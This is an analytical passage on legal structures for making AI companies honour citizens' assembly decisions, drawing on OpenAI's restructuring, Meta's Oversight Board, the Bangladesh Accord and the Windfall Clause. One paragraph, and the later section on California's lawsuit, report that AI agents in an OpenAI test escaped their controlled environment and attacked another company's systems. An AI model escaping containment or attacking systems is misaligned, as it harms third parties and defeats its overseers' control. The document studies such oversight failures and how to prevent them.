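The Foundation holds a special class of stock, Class N. While it holds that stock, it has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors. The memorandum also gives it "the power and authority" to remove them, but without the word "sole".

The missing word matters because a two-thirds vote of stockholders can also remove directors, as explained in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), an analysis by a coalition that campaigned against the original plan. The other stockholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, but that still lets them threaten a director who puts the mission ahead of their profits.

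The memorandum also leaves the Foundation's board free to give up the Class N shares, and with them the Foundation's control of the company. Most members of that board also sit on the company's board. A company that copied this arrangement should give the nonprofit the exclusive right to remove directors, and forbid it from giving up its shares without an assembly's approval.

#### Directors who may consider only the mission

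The company's charter requires its directors to consider only its mission on "safety and security issues". That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest", which a PBC's directors would normally balance against its mission.

The memorandum does not define safety and security, so OpenAI could argue that tailored political messages are an ordinary commercial matter, while its critics could argue that mass manipulation is a safety issue. Not For Private Gain calls it regrettable that the clause does not expressly cover other subjects on which money and mission may conflict, such as lobbying. The chatbot company could avoid the dispute by naming the subject: "In any decision about a Restricted Service, the directors shall consider only the public benefit stated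 in this Certificate."

Even a precisely worded clause would only stop directors from considering revenue, not dictate what they decide. They could still conclude that persuasive messages help citizens take part in politics. The clause would work better if the stated public benefit included implementing assemblies' decisions, and better still alongside Article Nine.

#### The committee's approval right

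OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its first members (OpenAI (2024)). Under the memorandum, it is a committee of the Foundation, and its chair may not be a director of the company. A contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards and halt a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

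The last point is the most useful for a drafter, because if the committee could act only when a model crossed a threshold, the company could avoid a halt by raising the threshold. It also makes sense to put the right in the contract, because the company cannot rewrite a contract alone and section 122(18) supports consent rights held by a stockholder such as the Foundation.

The description of the right is much weaker. The memorandum defines it as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring and refers to a September 2024 board resolution. OpenAI must give the contract to the attorney general but has published neither the contract nor the resolution, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what the committee may block. A contract that gave an assembly an approval right would have to be public, because the members need to know the extent of their power before they use it.

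#### Notice, termination and the court

The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four changes:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a charter amendment that materially weakens the Class N shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The 21 days begin only when the notice contains all the material facts, and the Foundation pays for any experts the attorney general hires to examine it. These are good terms to copy. Notice gives the attorney general time to go to court but no veto. The list also omits the clause that requires directors to consider only the mission, although deleting that clause would contradict another paragraph of the memorandum.

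The memorandum has no end date, and neither party can terminate it without the other's written consent. A new chief executive therefore cannot withdraw from it, though a new attorney general could agree to release OpenAI. Both parties accept the jurisdiction of the Superior Court in San Francisco, which avoids disputes over where to sue. The terms apply only to the parties, so users cannot sue to enforce them.

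The company must publish the "OpenAI Charter", which includes a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead. But Not For Private Gain points out that this promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation. Similarly, a company with a duty to publish an assembly's decision could fulfill that duty without carrying out the decision.

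### Putting an assembly in the committee's place

Some of these terms would work for an assembly with small changes, while others depend on a permanent body or on a government official.

| OpenAI's term | Use with an assembly |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints the company's directors | The nonprofit keeps this power, and assemblies choose some or all of the nonprofit's own directors |
| Directors consider only the mission on certain subjects | Reusable, if the charter names the subjects |
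| A contractual approval right | Reusable for a defined product, in a published contract |
| Power to halt a release | An assembly sets the conditions in advance, and a permanent committee applies them |
| The committee's chair attends the company's board meetings | Not suitable for 100 members, but an independent reviewer could attend |
| 21 days' notice of changes | Too short to convene an assembly, which would need several months |
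| Termination only by mutual consent | Reusable, if the convener must also consent and may do so only after an assembly approves |
| A named court | Reusable, if the convener can sue there too |
| An attorney general's signature | Not available on request |

An assembly could not take over the committee's urgent work, because test results may arrive on Monday for a model due out on Thursday, and interpreting them takes technical skill. But an assembly could decide beforehand that no model may launch if an independent tester can get it to write tailored political messages in more than 1% of attempts. The committee would check the figure and halt the release if it was too high. The committee could also add stricter conditions, but it could not relax the assembly's limit.

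A nonprofit also has more freedom than a business to let an assembly decide. Section 141(j) of Delaware's corporation law allows a corporation without stock to depart from the usual management rules in its charter. The nonprofit's charter could therefore let an assembly decide how to use the approval right and require the directors to carry out the decision. This reading of the statute is plausible, but a court might object if the charter left the directors with no way to protect the charity's purpose.

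Getting an attorney general to sign is the part of this arrangement that other companies would find hardest to copy. OpenAI had a strong reason to negotiate because its future investment depended on a restructuring, and it needed two attorneys general not to object. An ordinary for-profit company has no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect, but it could bring part of its structure under charity law by giving its special share to a charity. The attorney general would then supervise the charity, but would enforce only the charity's founding documents, not the company's public statements, so those documents must include the duty to follow assemblies.

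#### How much the charity should own

Few existing investors would accept a nonprofit parent that appoints the whole board. The chatbot company could instead have a charity, rather than the Deliberation Trust, hold the Class D share from Article Ten. The charity's only power would be to veto changes to Article Nine.

US tax law also favours the smaller role. A charity that gets its money from one company is usually a private foundation. A private foundation and its insiders together may generally own no more than 20% of a business's voting stock, though the foundation may always own up to 2%. The rules measure voting stock mainly by the power to elect directors, so a share that elects most of the board could exceed the limit, while a single share that elects nobody should fall within it.

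The charity should not depend on the company's share price either. OpenAI's Foundation has a 26% stake in the company and will receive more shares if the price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this rewards the Foundation for speed when the public might need caution. If an assembly's ban on tailored messages reduced the company's value by $1 billion, a charity with a 26% stake would lose $260 million. A fixed endowment paid at the start would remove that incentive.

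The charity would still need the company's help, for example to test a model or understand a technical change. OpenAI's memorandum handles this well by requiring the company to provide, free of charge, the staff, research and technology that the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The strength of that term depends on the board's independence, because directors who serve both organisations may never ask for much.

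### The committee's record so far

Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. He said its requests for information had caused delays on many other occasions, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), which reports the testimony in a review of the agreements, calls it encouraging but notes that the public does not know when or why the committee acted.

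The testimony is the best evidence that the power works, and it became public only because of a lawsuit against OpenAI. The testimony does not show how the committee would fare if it refused a profitable product outright. In *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), the legal scholar Maroussia Lévesque compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and argues that all three ultimately resolve tensions in favour of financial interests, whatever their legal form. Two delays of unknown length are not enough to refute her argument.

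In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in one of its tests had escaped their controlled environment and attacked another company's systems. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether OpenAI had told the committee about earlier warning signs, or whether the committee had any part in the decisions that led to the incident. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. An approval right is of little use if the company decides what the committee hears about, so a contract for an assembly should list the events the company must report and set a deadline for each report.

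The review raises two further problems. First, the committee's members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that the Foundation has given them their own staff, although it has hired people to make grants. Second, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, but his description leaves out the supervision the attorneys general had negotiated.

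The other problem is that the two boards had the same members, apart from Kolter. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that for directors in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The memorandum requires annual training for them on their separate duties, which may help a conscientious director but cannot remove the conflict.

#### What OpenAI has done since

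The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI named Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led alignment research at the company until 2021. Christiano joined the Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

The appointment came about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, accepts this but points out that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. Christiano gives the committee more expertise and a member willing to challenge the company, but the two directors who don't sit on both boards cannot outvote the nine who do when the Foundation's full board decides who should run the company.

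The company must also publish a report "at least annually" on its progress towards its mission. Not For Private Gain expected the first report by about late October 2026 and asked that it cover the committee's staff, its use of its powers and the meaning of "safety and security". OpenAI does not appear to have published it by early December. The memorandum gives no date for the first report, so whether it is late depends on how one reads "annually". A fixed deadline, such as 31 October each year, would have avoided this ambiguity.

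#### California's lawsuit

In November 2026 California's attorney general sued both the Foundation and the company over the July incident. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The complaint's caption cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not charity law.

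This is a sensible choice for the state because those laws let it seek civil penalties and a court order over the company's conduct without proving that the nonprofit's directors neglected their mission. But the choice means the case may end without a ruling on how far charity law governs the company's safety decisions.

CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations. The memorandum requires OpenAI to make senior people available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter and to provide timely information about its operations. Bonta still had to serve a subpoena on OpenAI in September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A charity that protected an assembly would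 have no subpoena power, so its contract would need to specify the documents the company must hand over.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's founding promise as a private citizen. He helped start OpenAI, donated $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company, alleging that they had breached a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit research lab into a commercial business, and had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft, a major investor, of helping them. According to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026), Musk wanted $150 billion paid to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure undone.

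The charitable trust claim depended on whether the founders' communications with Musk had created a trust with a fixed purpose and, if so, whether OpenAI's restructuring had breached it. OpenAI's lawyers said that the donations were made without conditions.

The jury never reached either of them, because the law allowed Musk only three years to bring the claim. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), Musk argued that the breach was complete, or that he learned of it, only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and OpenAI removed its limits on investors' profits. OpenAI replied that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had openly set up the for-profit business in 2019.

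On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. No court has therefore decided whether OpenAI's founders created a charitable trust or breached it.

Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California (The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality*, 2026). The court appears not to have ruled as of early December 2026. The appeal will be difficult, because the date on which a claimant should have discovered a breach is a question of fact, and the judge said that substantial evidence supported the jury. A verdict on timing does not make anything OpenAI did lawful, so Musk overstated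 its effect when he said the outcome would create "a precedent to loot charities" (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*).

#### Time limits on a founding promise

The pension fund in the *Moelis* case also lost because it sued too late. This is a particular risk with founding promises because companies tend to abandon them in stages. A supporter who sues at the first small change may have too little evidence of a breach, but if they wait for the decisive change, the time limit for suing may have started years earlier.

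Duties with fixed dates reduce this danger. If the chatbot company must convene an assembly by 1 March every second year and misses the deadline, everyone knows when the breach occurred. If it also misses the next deadline, the convener has a strong argument that this is a new breach with its own time limit. The founders can also use a charity to give an attorney general a role, which helps because California's attorney general has ten years to bring most cases about charitable assets.

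#### Who may sue besides the attorney general

Musk was an unusual claimant because he could pay for years of litigation and owned a competitor, xAI. OpenAI's lawyers portrayed the case as an attempt to sabotage a rival, and California's attorney general declined to join the lawsuit in 2025. Most supporters of a charity would not get as far, because donors generally lose the right to control a gift once they make it, unless they attached legally enforceable conditions.

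The chatbot company's founders could write such conditions into the gift agreement when they fund the charity that holds the Class D share. The agreement could state that the money is for enforcing assemblies' decisions and that the convener may sue if the charity uses it for anything else. A court could then interpret a signed text instead of having to reconstruct a promise from the founders' emails.

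The choice of state also affects who can sue. If the charity is a California nonprofit corporation, its officers and individual directors can sue for breach of charitable trust. So can people with a contractual or property interest in the charitable assets, and anyone the attorney general authorises to sue on the public's behalf. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a director could continue such a case after the rest of the board had declined to re-elect her. A director chosen by an assembly could therefore take the charity to court, and the other directors could not end the case by removing that director.

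A Delaware nonprofit would have more freedom to let an assembly make decisions, because California requires a board to direct a nonprofit's affairs. For a charity that holds one share and follows written instructions, California's wider right to sue probably matters more than that freedom. A British company could get a similar benefit from a charity in England and Wales, where a person with a sufficient interest in a charity can sue over its administration with permission from the Charity Commission or a court. Former members of an assembly would be more likely to qualify if the charity's constitution gave them a defined role, such as electing its trustees.

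## Contracts and independently funded bodies

A convener that signs a contract with the company can sue to enforce it without owning a share or waiting for an attorney general to act. The board can usually sign without a stockholder vote, so a contract is the quickest legal device to set up. The contract is still subject to the limits on what directors may give away, which are looser if the convener holds a share and can rely on section 122(18).

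The core of the chatbot company's contract might read:

> (1) The Convener shall hold an Assembly on Restricted Services by 1 March 2028 and in every second year after that. The Company shall pay the cost in advance.
>
> (2) The Company shall not offer a Restricted Service in breach of a Certified Decision.
>
> (3) The Convener, or any ten people who served on the most recent Assembly, may enforce paragraph 2.
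>
> (4) Money would not repair the harm from a breach of paragraph 2, and a court may order the Company to stop.
>
> (5) The Convener may not release the Company from paragraph 2, or settle a claim under it, unless an Assembly approves.

"Restricted Service" and "Certified Decision" mean the same as in Article Nine.

### What makes the promise enforceable

In *Osborn v. Kemp* (2010), a dispute over the sale of a house, the Delaware Supreme Court listed three requirements for a contract. The parties must intend to be bound, the terms must be definite enough to apply, and each side must give or promise something in return, which lawyers call consideration. Courts check that consideration exists, but not whether it is fair.

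The convener's promise to run assemblies is consideration, and it can support both the company's promise to pay the convener and its promise to follow the assemblies' decisions. Work the convener has already done does not count as consideration, so if the company promises to follow an assembly that has already reported, the convener has given nothing new in return. The parties should therefore sign before the members meet.

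Paragraph 2 refers to a decision that does not yet exist. This does not necessarily make it too vague to enforce, since people often agree to sell something at a price a valuer will set later. But a judge must be able to tell from the finished decision what the company is forbidden to do.

The company might follow the contract's wording and still defeat its purpose, for example by licensing its model to a partner that sells tailored messages. Delaware courts read a duty of good faith into every contract, but use it only to fill gaps. English courts seldom imply such a duty. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a study of a proposed pledge by AI developers, therefore recommends stating the contract's purpose at the start and adding specific prohibitions. It also suggests, for example, requiring the developer to give notice before transferring certain intellectual property, so that the other party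 has time to ask a court to stop the transfer.

### Who may enforce it

The convener is a party to the contract and can sue, but it may prefer to keep a paying client happy. The contract can also give the right to sue to other people, called third-party beneficiaries. Delaware law requires that the parties intended to benefit those people, as a gift or to satisfy an existing obligation, and that the benefit is a material part of the contract's purpose.

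Voters in general would probably fail this test, because almost any contract about a chatbot affects them only indirectly. Former assembly members have a better case if the contract names them as a group and gives them the right to sue, as paragraph 3 does. Requiring ten of them to act together discourages a lawsuit by one disappointed member. The contract must also omit the clause, found in most commercial contracts, that denies rights to anyone who did not sign.

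American law usually lets the original parties change a contract until a beneficiary has relied on it, agreed to it at a party's request or sued. Without paragraph 5, the company and the convener could cancel the members' rights before anyone used them. Britain's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets a contract benefit people who join a class after the parties sign, such as assembly members who have not yet been chosen.

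### What a court would order

Courts normally award damages, which aim to put the claimant where it would have been if the other party had kept its promise. If the company sells tailored messages in defiance of an assembly, the convener has still received its fee. Voters suffer instead, and nobody can say how much a misleading message harmed each of them.

Once a claimant proves that it lost something, a court may estimate how much, and it resolves doubts against a party that broke its promise deliberately. In *SIGA v. PharmAthene* (2015), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld $113 million in damages after a company broke a promise to negotiate a licence for a smallpox drug, although nobody knew exactly what the drug would have earned. The convener, however, would have difficulty proving that it lost anything itself.

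*Crispo v. Musk* (2023) illustrates that difficulty. Elon Musk's agreement to buy Twitter counted the stockholders' lost profit on their shares as part of Twitter's damages. The Court of Chancery explained that Twitter could not recover this money for itself, because it would never have belonged to Twitter. The legislature changed the rule in 2024, but only for merger agreements, so a convener still cannot simply collect damages for harm to voters.

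#### Orders to perform

A court can instead order the company to keep its promise, a remedy called specific performance, or forbid it from continuing the breach. Judges have discretion over both. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, warns that a court will not grant specific performance if the claimant gave no consideration, even when the promise is in a formal deed. A court will also refuse if the order would make the company break a contract with a third party that acted in good faith. If the chatbot company had already promised tailored messages to a customer acting in good faith, the convener might receive only damages.

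A ban on selling a defined service is easier to enforce than an order to build something, because it needs far less supervision. In *Co-operative Insurance v. Argyll Stores* (1997), Britain's highest court refused to make a supermarket chain keep a loss-making shop open, even though its lease required it to, partly because judges might have had to supervise the business repeatedly. A judge asked to make the chatbot company develop "a good tool" for detecting tailored messages would have the same worry.

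Paragraph 4 also helps, because the convener would not have to put a value on the damage to an election. In *Martin Marietta v. Vulcan* (2012), a company had used confidential information in a hostile takeover bid, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld an order delaying the bid for four months. The parties had agreed in their contract that money would not be an adequate remedy, and the court held that this was enough to establish irreparable harm. Judges can still refuse an order for other reasons.

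#### Agreed damages

The parties can also agree on the damages in advance. Delaware courts enforce the agreed amount if the loss was hard to predict and the amount is reasonable, but not if it is a penalty. In *Brazen v. Bell Atlantic* (1997), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a $550 million fee for abandoning a merger between two telephone companies.

The convener would have to tie its figure to a legitimate loss. The contract could list the costs of a new assembly, independent testing and a campaign to warn voters about the messages. Those costs might total $20 million, but they are very unlikely to reach $500 million.

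English law is more generous. The test is whether the sum is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" in having the promise kept. In *ParkingEye v. Beavis* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park. The operator had lost no money from the overstay, but it had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces available. A convener could argue that it has a similar interest in making the public's decisions effective.

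A company can avoid much of this problem by promising either to follow the assembly's decision or to pay a stated amount. Paying would not break the contract, so the rule against penalties is less likely to apply. The $20 million payment to an independent fund would work this way. But this also lets the company lawfully reject the assembly's decision as long as it pays.

### Arbitration and escrow

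Arbitration replaces the judge with one or more private arbitrators whom the parties help to choose. The parties can pick people who understand AI, and courts in more than 170 countries will generally enforce the arbitrators' decision under a treaty called the New York Convention. However, courts seldom correct an arbitrator's mistakes, and the proceedings are often secret. Normally only people who have agreed to arbitrate can take part, so if assembly members are entitled to enforce the contract, it should expressly let them use arbitration. It should also let them ask an ordinary court for an urgent order, since an election might be over before the arbitrators are appointed.

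An expert can settle some disputes better than an arbitrator can. For example, the contract can make the independent tester's count of tailored messages final. Arbitrators would decide harder questions, such as whether a message about local taxes counts as tailored.

Escrow, in which a neutral agent holds money and releases it on fixed conditions, makes the company prove that it complied. The chatbot company could deposit $60 million for three years. Each year, the agent would return $20 million if the tester certified that the company had followed the assembly's decisions. Otherwise, the agent would pay that year's share to a charity that neither the company nor the convener controls. The money should not go to the convener, who would then profit from finding a breach.

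*Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024) gives this design some support. The Delaware Supreme Court enforced an agreement under which former partners lost deferred payments if they competed with their old firm. It treated not competing as a condition of payment and did not review the loss as a penalty. The ruling less clearly covers the company's deposit, because the company would be forfeiting its own money. The parties should therefore still choose an amount they can justify.

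A separate account should pay for the convener's work. If running assemblies and testing the chatbot costs $5 million a year, $25 million paid at the start would cover five years. The convener also needs a reserve for legal fees that it can spend without asking the company.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, then called Facebook, set up the Oversight Board Trust in October 2019 and promised it $130 million. According to Business Law Today (2019), the company used Delaware's policy of freedom of contract to create a purpose trust for a body that would review Meta's decisions. Meta later agreed to contribute another $150 million, which the Oversight Board described as irrevocable and usable only for the trust's purpose.

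The trust owns a limited liability company, which the trustees also manage. The company contracts with the Board's members and employs its staff. Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019) gave the trust responsibility for payroll, reviewing the annual budget, and formally appointing and removing members.

Meta cannot dismiss an Oversight Board member over a ruling it dislikes. Under the board's bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), removing a member requires a breach of the code of conduct, a two-thirds vote of the other members and the trustees' approval. Members vote on candidates for vacant seats, and the trustees, acting as managers, appoint the winners.

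Meta kept control in other ways. Under the current trust agreement (Oversight Board, 2026), the trustees can amend the agreement only with Meta's consent. Meta must also consent to any change to the Board's charter, which defines the Board's authority. Nobody has to add more money to the trust, apart from one exception in the section on trustees' liability.

#### Binding rulings and advice

The charter requires Meta to carry out the Board's ruling on an individual post unless doing so could break the law. Recommendations about policy are advisory, though Meta has promised to answer them publicly. In 2023, for example, the Board ordered Meta to remove a Facebook video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend him.

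The Board still uses both powers. In September 2026 it made Facebook take down deepfakes of a councillor in Scotland and a Muslim campaigner, and issued nine recommendations (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*).

Between 2020 and 2025, Meta's Oversight Board made over 300 advisory recommendations, and Meta implemented about 75% of them, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. That is a good record for advice, but in this figure a small change to a notice counts as much as a costly change to an algorithm.

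In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, replaced it with notes written by users, and relaxed its rules on hateful conduct. These were some of its largest policy changes in years, and it made them without first asking the Board for an opinion. This broke no binding promise, because Meta had never agreed to let the Board decide its policies. The Board could review posts under the new rules and criticise the changes, but it could not restore the old rules.

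Meta has gone years without following some of the Oversight Board's advice. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board asked Meta to measure how well it protects elections and to publish the results. In October 2026, the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta still had no such public measures. It also criticised Meta for wrongly removing a US protest group's Instagram account and restricting the Brazilian president's advertising accounts.

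#### The Board's money

In 2024 Meta pledged the Oversight Board at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). In May 2026 the Board announced additional funding to keep it running through 2028, which MediaPost puts at $13 million. That is less than half of one year's funding under the earlier pledge, although it adds to whatever the trust still holds. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Board co-chair Paolo Carozza welcomed the money and praised Meta for accepting a degree of independent scrutiny that other companies had not.

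The outlook may be worse than that announcement suggested. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* cites unnamed sources who said Meta had told board members it might stop paying after 2028. They also said that Meta had cut the budget significantly, planned further cuts and was referring fewer cases, and that staff expected more layoffs. One option under discussion was for the trust to create a new body to serve other technology companies. The trust's purpose already allows this because it covers "one or more online platforms".

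Meta has kept its promise to obey individual rulings because each one is easy to carry out and anyone can see whether a post is still up. The trust has protected the Board's members from dismissal and its money from being withdrawn at will, but the Board's future still depends on Meta, which decides whether to pay again and writes the policies that the Board applies.

The Collective Intelligence Project suggests that an AI company could sign a similar contract with a council of experts and members of the public. The company could copy the trust and its subsidiary, but it should specify which policies the council controls and agree to fund the council as long as those policies last.

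### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Many clothing brands already had voluntary codes of conduct for their suppliers. The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh replaced these promises with a contract between brands and trade unions. According to Covington (2018), the law firm that represented the unions, about 200 brands and retailers from over 20 countries signed the Accord, which covered more than 1,600 suppliers.

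Independent inspectors examined the factories, and the brands had to make their suppliers fix any hazards by set deadlines. The brands also had to negotiate terms that let the factories afford the repairs. Each brand paid for the programme in proportion to how much it bought, up to $500,000 a year.

A dispute went first to a steering committee with equal numbers of union and company representatives. Either side could then take it to binding arbitration, and the winner could ask the courts of the brand's home country to enforce the award.

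#### What the arbitrations produced

Two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, brought cases against two brands in July and October 2016. They argued that one brand had not made its factories fix hazards in time, "leaving thousands of workers in dangerous conditions", in the words of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand*. They also said it had not made the repairs financially feasible.

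The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) describes the two cases. Three arbitrators took office in February 2017. In September they ruled that the claims could proceed and that some information could be public, but kept the brands' names secret. They planned a hearing on the merits for March 2018, but one brand settled in December 2017 and the other in January 2018. The arbitrators closed both cases in July 2018, after the brands had met the settlement terms, so they never ruled on whether either brand had broken the Accord.

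The second settlement was worth $2.3 million and covered more than 150 factories, according to IndustriALL. That comes to at most about $15,000 a factory, which would not pay for major structural repairs. Together, the two settlements helped well over 200 factories. *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases closed* (The Independent, Bangladesh, 2018) reported that the Accord would distribute the money among the eligible factories.

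These results were modest, but the prospect of a hearing made two large companies pay for repairs, and no voluntary code had given the unions that power. The Accord worked because the unions had their own members and income, the deadlines were clear, and inspectors outside the brands' control supplied evidence. The duty to make repairs "financially feasible" was harder to apply because it depended on private negotiations over prices.

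The process was also slow and expensive. The cases ended two years after the first claim, and the unions relied on lawyers who worked for free. A convener without similar help might have to give up. The cases produced no ruling on what the Accord required, so other brands had none to learn from.

The original Accord lasted five years. The new agreement that took effect in May 2018 kept arbitration and named the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague to handle future cases. An AI company's contract could also name its tribunal from the start, to avoid an argument over the rules after a breach.

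### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) is the most developed legal analysis of a contractual pledge by AI developers. It proposes that AI companies promise to donate part of any extraordinary profits, and that they make this promise before they know whether they will earn any. The percentage donated would rise in brackets, like income tax, as a company's annual profits grew as a share of the world's economic output.

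| Part of annual profits, as a share of world output | Share of that part to donate |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is about $488 billion.

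#### May directors give so much away?

A stockholder could object that directors have no right to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. Delaware courts require corporate donations to be reasonable and use the limit on tax deductions, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. A $488 billion donation might approach or exceed that limit, and the clause would require far more if profits were higher.

In *The Windfall Clause*, a longer report on the proposal, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the directors made it. They suppose that a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of such profits by 2060 and would then owe $488 billion every year. Discounting future payments by 10% a year, they put the expected cost at about $649 million in 2019, which is about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. In return, the company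 might gain goodwill from employees, customers and governments, so the business judgment rule should protect the decision.

The paper compares the clause to stock options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when the company was small, and he later made more than $5.3 billion from them. That would have been absurd pay for running a company worth $100 million, but nobody could have known in 2005 what the options would be worth.

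The argument is more persuasive for a remote event than for an assembly that will meet every two years and may well decide something expensive. The chatbot company can still use the method. If its directors estimate a 40% chance that an assembly will ban a service worth $50 million a year, the expected cost is $20 million a year, which they can compare with the value of public trust. A cap on the cost of any one decision would make the estimate more credible.

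Directors might validly sign the promise and later face a claim that keeping it would breach their duties. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that if the original decision was a proper business judgment, the directors should not have to break the contract later. They add that courts are reluctant to take away an innocent party's contract rights. In a 2012 case about the energy company El Paso, a judge thought that stockholders would probably prove wrongdoing in the sale of the company, but refused to rewrite the agreement to the buyer's disadvantage. A convener would have the same protection only if it had not helped the directors breach their duties.

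Stockholders also have limited time to object. O'Keefe and colleagues put the usual period at three years from signing and cite *Kahn v. Seaboard* (1993), in which the Court of Chancery held that new payments under an old contract do not restart that period.

#### Loopholes

The report considers what happens if a company sells its most valuable AI to a buyer that never signed the clause. The seller would count the sale price as profit, so a fair price would still produce a donation. The sale price would not protect an assembly's decision in the same way, because the money would give voters no say over how the buyer uses the AI. The contract, like the charter, should therefore allow a sale only if the buyer accepts the same restrictions.

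Other loopholes will be harder to foresee. Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that a company with $11 trillion in annual profits could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for a single year (reproduced in *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*). Bova, Müller and Harack are more optimistic in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021). In their mathematical model of companies racing to build powerful AI, companies often gain by joining the clause and rarely want to withdraw, even after they learn how capable their rivals are. But this result covers the decision to support the clause during the race, while Leike is concerned about a winner that no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

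### How contractual promises fail

A convener that depends on one company for its income has a reason to avoid offending it. The company can apply pressure without making threats, by approving next year's budget late or asking whether so many independent experts are necessary. Paying in advance reduces this pressure, but the convener's staff will still think about the next contract as the money runs low. The company could instead pay into a fund that supports several conveners, with an outside body choosing among them.

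The convener itself needs supervision. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne's proposal that nonprofits give an outside "contract plaintiff" the right to monitor their managers and sue them for neglecting the mission. The convener could grant that right to a civil liberties group, which could then act if the convener ignored an obvious breach.

A company can also keep every promise until the contract ends and then decline to renew it. If the contract expires in 2032, the chatbot company can plan to launch tailored messages in 2033. A contract with no end date would only partly solve this, because courts often let either party end such a contract on reasonable notice, and a permanent restriction looks more like an arrangement for governing the company. A renewable term is safer. The contract could run for six years and renew automatically unless an assembly, after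 hearing the company's reasons, agrees to let it lapse. The company's directors could still argue that this restricts their successors for too long, so the fiduciary out discussed earlier would remain important.

A company could also escape its commitment less visibly by settling, since the parties to a contract can usually agree to end a dispute on any terms they like. The unions in Bangladesh used their settlements to pay for repairs, which was close to what the Accord had promised. But a convener might accept $10 million for its other projects and let the company sell the banned messages. Paragraph 5 prevents this by requiring an assembly's approval, and the contract should require that the proposed terms be made public before the members vote. OpenAI's unpublished contract with its nonprofit parent has no comparable outside check on how the two resolve disagreements, apart from the attorneys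 general.

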